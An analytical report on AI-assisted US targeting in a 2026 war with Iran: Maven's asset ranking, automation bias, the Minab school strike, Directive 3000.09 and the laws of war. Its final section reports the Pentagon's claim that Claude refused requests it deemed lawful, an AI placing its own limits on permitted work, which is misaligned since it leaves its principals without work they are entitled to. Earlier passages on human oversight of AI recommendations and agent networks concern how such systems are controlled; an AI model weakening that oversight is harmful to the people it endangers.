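### How the assets get their ranks

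Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published the ranking method. The recommender may solve one assignment problem that covers all the targets and assets, or it may score the assets for each target separately. The difference affects what an officer should do with the list.

Suppose two aircraft could reach two targets in the following times. (These and the other small examples use invented numbers.)

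| | Minutes to the launcher | Minutes to the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10 | 11 |
| Aircraft B | 12 | 40 |

Software that scores assets for one target at a time ranks A first for both targets. If the officer handling the launcher approves first, A is no longer available for the radar, and B needs 40 minutes to get there, by which time the radar may have moved. Software that plans for both targets together sends B to the launcher and A to the radar, and both arrive within 12 minutes.

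With joint planning, the launcher's list would show B on top although A is faster. An officer who looked only at that list might think this was an error and switch to A, which would save two minutes on the launcher but lose 29 on the radar. With separate scoring, A would be on top, and the officer should ask who else needs it before accepting it. An officer who doesn't know which method the software uses can't tell a mistake from a sensible compromise. A line under each option saying how it affects other targets would solve this.

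Computing time is unlikely to prevent a joint plan. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Stanley wrote in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is about one munition per target, the easy case that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. Refuelling and shared escorts would make the problem harder, but it should still be possible to compute a good joint plan.

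Combining several factors into one rank also requires weights. If one aircraft arrives two minutes sooner and another returns with more fuel, someone has to decide how many minutes a tonne of fuel is worth. None of the factors that CSIS and Sandboxx name concerns harm to civilians. CSIS writes that the interface includes the locations of civilian populations, so a user can see them on the map. But an asset could still rank first because it is close, even if it carries a larger bomb than the target needs.

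Target values may now come partly from software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that after Palantir combined Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude, commanders could generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. (The Pentagon has since moved to remove Claude in a contract dispute.) Such a rank plays the same role as Vⱼ, the target value in the assignment formula. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries New York Times reporting, states that Claude "does not directly create targets". Both accounts can be true if the model sorts and ranks existing records, in which case the quality of its lists depends on those records.

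### Processed, nominated and struck

Press accounts of Maven give large numbers that count different things. The most reliable are the counts of targets struck. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, and CSIS reports more than 1,000 for the first day. Klare cites a White House count of over 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

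Maven's contribution to this is harder to determine. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American forces planned without Maven. The tenfold and twofold figures must measure different things. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft, ships and missiles are in range.

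The Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises the interview in which she gave these figures. The higher figure is about fifteen times the average number of targets that US forces struck daily.

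Sandboxx writes that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The number likely comes from a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study, which gives 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the "ultimate goal" for the system and the soldiers using it. Someone may have misreported this goal as a capability.

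| What the figure counts | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, as a goal | 1,000 an hour | Army Times |
| Targets nominated, at most | 1,000 an hour | Sandboxx |
| Targets processed, before language models | About 1,000 a day | GZERO Media |
| Targets processed, with language models | 5,000 a day | GZERO Media |
| Targets struck, first day of the war | Over 1,000 | CSIS |
| Targets struck, average over 38 days | About 340 a day | Klare (total divided by days) |

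The gap between 5,000 and 340 doesn't show that people rejected the rest. Some of the 5,000 may be duplicates or waiting for a free aircraft, and the system may rarely run at full capacity. A count of the targets that people rejected, with their reasons, would be more informative than any number in the table.

The best-known staffing figure also comes from the CSET study. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This compares exercises with a war, and it may also leave out people outside the cell, such as the analysts who keep the target databases up to date. The small cell depends on their work at least as much as the large one did.

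### What approval amounts to

In March, Cooper stressed the official position that people keep the final authority over every strike, Defence Industry Europe reports. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It supports this with a good argument from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven. Cukor says that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes, software that cut the 97 minutes of collection to 2 would make the work twenty times faster and still leave the analyst 3 minutes to think.

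Analysts using the slow method also missed a great deal. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because it had too few analysts. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

But once collection takes almost no time, any further time saved on a target has to come from analysis. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. If the two multiply, 100 minutes become 2, less than the 3 minutes that Cukor's analysts spent thinking. Some of that thinking must then have been dropped or moved into the software. The figures are rough, though, and part of the gain may come from working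 on several targets in parallel.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who at first distrusted the system, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Even a trained soldier who began as a sceptic can develop this habit, though one man's recollection can't show how common it is.

Experiments have measured the tendency. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had only the gauges, and others also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for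 those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

Those results came from students in a simulated flight task with no lives at stake, so they may not apply to officers in a war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a newer experiment that is closer to the military problem. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, in some cases with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that short courses could leave soldiers prone to over-reliance if they teach how to operate the software but not how it fails.

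The flight task was easier than real targeting in one respect, because the students always had a correct gauge to check. An officer who doubts a recommendation may have only the database entry that produced it.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She explained that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit the system's decisions afterwards.

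### Seconds per target

An article in War on the Rocks estimates that 1,000 strikes a day would leave about 86 seconds for each decision, dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by the number of strikes. This assumes that a single post handles every decision, one at a time. A staff can share the work, so the time available also depends on the size of the staff and the number of checks.

As an illustration, take a cell of 20 people in two shifts, with ten on duty at any moment.

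| Who reviews | At 1,000 targets a day | At 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| One officer on duty approves every target | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Ten people share the targets | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ten people, three separate checks for each target | 4.8 minutes | 58 seconds |
| The same, with half their time spent on other work | 2.4 minutes | 29 seconds |

The three checks might cover the identity of the target, the risk to civilians and the choice of asset. If the approving officer also has to compare five ranked assets for each target, the 17 seconds in the first row allow about 3.5 seconds per option. A cell of 2,000 people on the same shifts would have 24 person-hours for each of 1,000 targets, whereas a cell of 20 can process the same number but spends a hundredth as long on each.

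When reviewers have more targets to check and less time, the number of wrong approvals grows faster than the number of targets. Suppose one target in 200 is wrong. A list of 1,000 then contains five wrong targets, and reviewers who catch 80 percent of them approve one. A list of 5,000 contains 25. If hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent of those, they approve 15, which is fifteen times as many wrong approvals from a list five times as long.

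Staff can check fixed sites before the war begins, though, so dividing up the seconds of a single day understates the time available for them. With five days of preparation, the ten people on duty could give each of 1,000 targets 72 minutes. The extra time helps only if they consult a source other than the record used to list the target.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state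 media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT.

NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran did it. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though press reports differ on which war crime. The Pentagon has not released its full report. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to the defence secretary want to delay it until after the November elections. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

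They describe an error in the main US targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The land had once belonged to a military compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

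NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, after the pitch and the markings had appeared. The officials may have used older or less detailed images than reported, or may not have recognised what they saw.

The officials also blame the rush to finish the target list and cuts to the civilian-protection staff, who never reviewed the site. Old records were a known problem. The Oman Observer reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, and that officers were supposed to check old entries against newer images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, from three sources, that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to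 recheck outdated intelligence.

Accounts of AI's role have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on "human error in wartime". By September, Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their explanation that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick saw the same kind of mistake in the flight task, when students whose aid gave no alert missed what the gauges plainly showed.

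The most direct link to a machine recommendation is in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg investigation as reporting that the mislabelled site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day. This is a second-hand summary of what anonymous officials said about an unpublished inquiry, so it falls well short of proof. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the strike, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the school by itself. None of these accounts blames the ranking of assets. Any recommender, however good, would have matched a weapon to the site once it was listed as a military facility.

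According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows that its software caused the error. The first point has some merit, because planners with paper files would have found the same wrong label in the same database and might have made the same mistake. But a slower process would have put fewer sites on the first day's list and left more time for someone to look at a recent image. People who expect software to catch stale data may also stop looking for it themselves. Even the full report may not establish whether the school would have survived without Maven.

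The two accounts of warnings lead to different remedies. If Maven displayed no warning that the entry was old, the software needs a check. Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg. If officials saw warnings and ignored them, more warnings may do little good. A hard constraint would be stronger, such as a rule that no asset may appear for a target until somebody has confirmed the target against an image less than 90 days old. That rule might have removed much of the naval target list, since those records were old. Commanders under orders for an overwhelming assault would have wanted exemptions, and the rule would have protected the school only if they had to request one for each site.

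### Agents that prepare options continuously

The Pentagon announced a tool called Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a company led by veterans of the military and intelligence services. The department says that the tool "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

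In the version of Maven that Stanley demonstrated, a person starts the process by accepting a detection. Agents that scan continuously can start it themselves, so the number of options no longer depends on how many the staff asks for. An agent that reads 500 reports and presents five options has not formally selected a target, but its output determines which five a busy commander will consider. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap". The same article also proposes using AI as an opponent that continually tests the recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. To test the Minab entry, this AI would have needed a recent image or the analysts' notes from 2019, as well as the main database.

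The department promises rigorous testing and oversight of the network, but this may be difficult at the scale it plans. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices are building their own agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). The official said that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

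## US rules on human judgement, and the wider debate

The Pentagon's assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision depends on the rules behind it. The main one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a Patriot battery is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode.

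A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. If an officer approves twenty listed vehicles and the weapon attacks those twenty, it is semi-autonomous. If the officer approves an area and a type of vehicle, and the weapon finds the vehicles itself, it is autonomous. The definitions are less clear when an officer accepts fifty unrelated sites with one click, because the officer has formally selected all of them but may not have looked at any.

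### Does the directive cover software that only recommends?

A semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the targets. Decision-support tools do much of this, so a recommender built into a weapon system falls under the directive.

But the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It uses a Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers a weapon together with the equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. Patriot's fire-control software is clearly part of a weapon system. The Maven Smart System is a less clear case, because the aircraft and missiles it ranks can operate without it. The directive is more naturally read as excluding Maven, though a lawyer could argue otherwise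 if staff did little more than pass its choices to a launcher. On that reading, the directive's rules on testing and interfaces apply to the software in a single Patriot battery but not to Maven, which is used for thousands of strikes.

The department's five ethical principles for AI, which date from 2020, still apply. They refer to its AI capabilities in general and require well-defined uses and auditable methods. According to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the directive does not apply to the CIA, and the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

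### What "appropriate" requires

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated edition that the 2023 revision kept this wording and that it has been central to the American position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association objects that the revision still does not explain the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities.

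American diplomats have defended the vagueness of "appropriate" on the grounds that different weapons need different kinds of judgement. This is fair, since a rule requiring two minutes of thought before every launch would hardly affect a planned airstrike but would make Patriot useless against ballistic missiles. Still, a developer can't tell from the word whether a particular design passes.

The directive also requires only that systems "allow" judgement. An interface that shows an officer all the evidence and sets no time limit does so, even if a commander later assigns that officer 5,000 targets a day. The directive separately requires commanders to use weapon systems with appropriate care and in line with their testing and training, and a limit on workload would have to come from that duty.

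Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its first operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that engage equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or saturation attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the second exemption. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review or the requirement for human judgement.

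Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so a programme manager who wants to avoid that review has a reason to keep an approval button, whether or not the person pressing it has time to think.

### Turning the directive into tests

Several of the requirements are specific enough to test. The directive lets the department's testers choose the methods, so the tests below are only illustrations.

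| Requirement | Possible test | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Complete engagements within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Simulate engagements and count those that go past either limit | The assignment |
| Account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Move simulated civilians closer to a target and see whether the plan changes | The assignment |
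| Use data sources that staff can audit | Ask staff to find the date and origin of a target's record | The option shown |
| Show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs | Ask operators what will happen if they return a launcher to ready | The option shown |
| Allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Hide known bad options among good ones and count how many operators reject | The act of approval |

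The question about returning a launcher to ready might have exposed the misunderstanding behind the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. The test of human judgement is the most informative but has no pass mark. Suppose that operators reject 16 of 20 bad options when they have a minute for each, and 8 of 20 when they have 17 seconds. The test would show that the faster pace is dangerous, but someone would still have to decide which result is appropriate.

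The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The twenty hypothetical vehicle strikes, each just under the cap, could therefore still count as unintended because of their total harm. Developers could test for this only if the commander wrote down the intent before the software ran. Otherwise, they could only check each strike against the cap.

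### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it and quoted parts in a story that The Straits Times published as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

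In the quoted passages, the doctrine states that a human initiates actions in current systems and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Both passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they describe an expectation and do not by themselves give any system permission to fire.

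"Initiates actions" could mean several things. The agents in the Agent Network initiate work when they scan intelligence and prepare an option, but a person can still ignore the result. If software initiates an attack and a person only monitors it, the attack goes ahead unless the person objects in time, as with Patriot in automatic mode. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI, keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Until the full text is public, outsiders can't judge how much weight to give each passage.

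On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an order to speed up AI adoption that also revokes certain Biden administration restrictions. The update to the directive is meant to keep pace with AI and ensure that the systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement settles who may approve an attack but not how well that person has to understand it, so an officer with full authority can approve an option in one second.

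The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version, although the Pentagon could have issued a new one without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine. Whoever revises the text will face the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

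On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command is still a concept, according to The National Law Review. The president can create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and its planned powers over budgets and purchasing may require legislation. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The mission statement she quotes from it concerns large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and does not mention human judgement.

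In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the military expands, rather than declarations of readiness on paper. Realistic trials would provide better evidence than the unverified percentages from the DASH experiments. However, Directive 3000.09 treats combat as operational use, so an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it or receive a waiver before anyone can collect evidence from combat. Success in combat may also be measured by the number of targets destroyed, which is easier to count than the number wrongly approved.

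### The law that applies to any attack

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a person or a program proposed it. The most detailed treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 states as parties, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, so it bound neither side in the 2026 war. Both must still follow customary law, which binds all states and includes the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States accepts those rules but disputes some of the protocol's details.

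Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. This rule limits the target list, so it applies before any weapon is assigned. Under the protocol, if there is doubt whether a school or other normally civilian place is being used for military purposes, the attacker must presume it is not. A developer could build in that presumption by keeping an unverified site off the list until someone confirms its military use. Testers could add known civilian sites with outdated military labels to a copy of the database and count how many the system proposes for attack.

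The rule of proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. That judgement can't be reduced to a single number, as the examples with invented caps and penalties illustrate. A developer can test whether the software displays the expected harm and the evidence for it beside each option, but the person who approves the attack is responsible for the judgement.

The rules on precautions are the most useful to the developer. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. To test this last duty, the developer could change a target's record from "barracks" to "school" after approval and measure how long the software takes to alert the crew. The design fails the test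 if the alert arrives after launch and nobody can divert the weapon.

Another precaution applies directly to ranking. When attackers can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage, the protocol requires them to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has denied that this rule is part of customary law. Suppose two depots are each worth 30, and a strike would cause 10 units of expected harm at one and 2 at the other. A model without a term for harm ranks them equally and may put either first. Using harm to break ties puts the less dangerous depot first, but if the more dangerous one is worth 31, there is no tie and the software ranks it first. Someone therefore has to decide how close two values must be to count as similar, and a tester can then check the ranking against that decision.

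Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds only parties to the protocol, but the United States has long reviewed new weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires such reviews for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Lawyers disagree over whether software that only recommends attacks is a "means or method of warfare".

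These reviews examine a weapon and its expected use rather than each strike, so they can go out of date when the weapon changes. In DASH-2, developers changed their code during 45-minute simulations. The directive requires a legal review for modifications, but the Pentagon wants some reviews to go faster. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to a department release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be enough time for a jammer that resembles an approved one, but it is very little for software whose behaviour depends on data the lawyers have never seen.

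### Speed, involvement and control

The Pentagon wants to give software a larger role because a force that waits for people to check every option may lose to a faster one that does not. This argument is clearly right for missile defence, since a crew can't check every track in a saturation attack. It is much weaker for fixed buildings, which staff can check days before an attack. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, who can imagine AI choosing targets but says people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend".

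Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence said in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set on a system beforehand. The second kind is fairly easy to test, because a developer can record who set each limit and check that no assignment breaks it. But the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado would have passed such a test, because it worked within limits that people had set, even though its classification criteria were far too broad.

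In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted that decision-support software could help people protect civilians by gathering and analysing more information. It also warned that over-reliance on the output could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law, and it wanted people to keep control and judgement wherever lives are at stake. For a developer, this means testing the officer and the software together, since even accurate software can make an officer less careful.

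Campaigners want a requirement for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. They generally mean that the person in charge understands the target, the weapon and the surroundings, has time to decide, and can stop the attack. A tester could check this by asking officers, just after an approval, what the target is, how recent the evidence is and who is nearby. An officer who can't answer had little control over the decision. "Meaningful" has no agreed threshold either, but it sets a minimum, whereas "appropriate" could permit almost no involvement if the circumstances seemed to call for it.

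States brought these views to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. They agreed that a group of governmental experts would spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging its limits, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

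About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. A month earlier in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

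Even a strong treaty might not cover systems that prepare ranked options, because the new mandate concerns autonomous weapons. If a person approves each strike, a system can find the targets, value them and rank the attacks without counting as an autonomous weapon.

### Limits set by contract

An AI supplier can also limit how customers use its products. Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon used in the Iran war, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

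When negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 under two laws, and the company sued. The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited one agency where Claude had declined to help with researchers' questions and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The company denied being a supply chain risk and said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy.

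The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one had no basis in the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority held requires no hostile intent. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. A spokesperson says in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the Pentagon has since stopped using the company's products. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling.

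The Pentagon's practical concern is that a model will refuse lawful requests, and Anthropic's is that it will make serious errors. Developers could partly test both by running the model on thousands of realistic military requests and counting how often each happens. A high rate of either would be a good reason not to depend on the model in combat. If both rates were low, the two sides would still disagree over who should decide how it is used.

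The contract term that Anthropic wanted is harder to test because it limits approval, not the assignment or the option. It would have let Claude rank targets for an officer who accepts each one within seconds, but not for a launcher that fires by itself, though Claude's output could be identical in both cases. To check compliance, Anthropic would need to know what happens to the list after Claude returns it, which it may be unable to see on a classified network.
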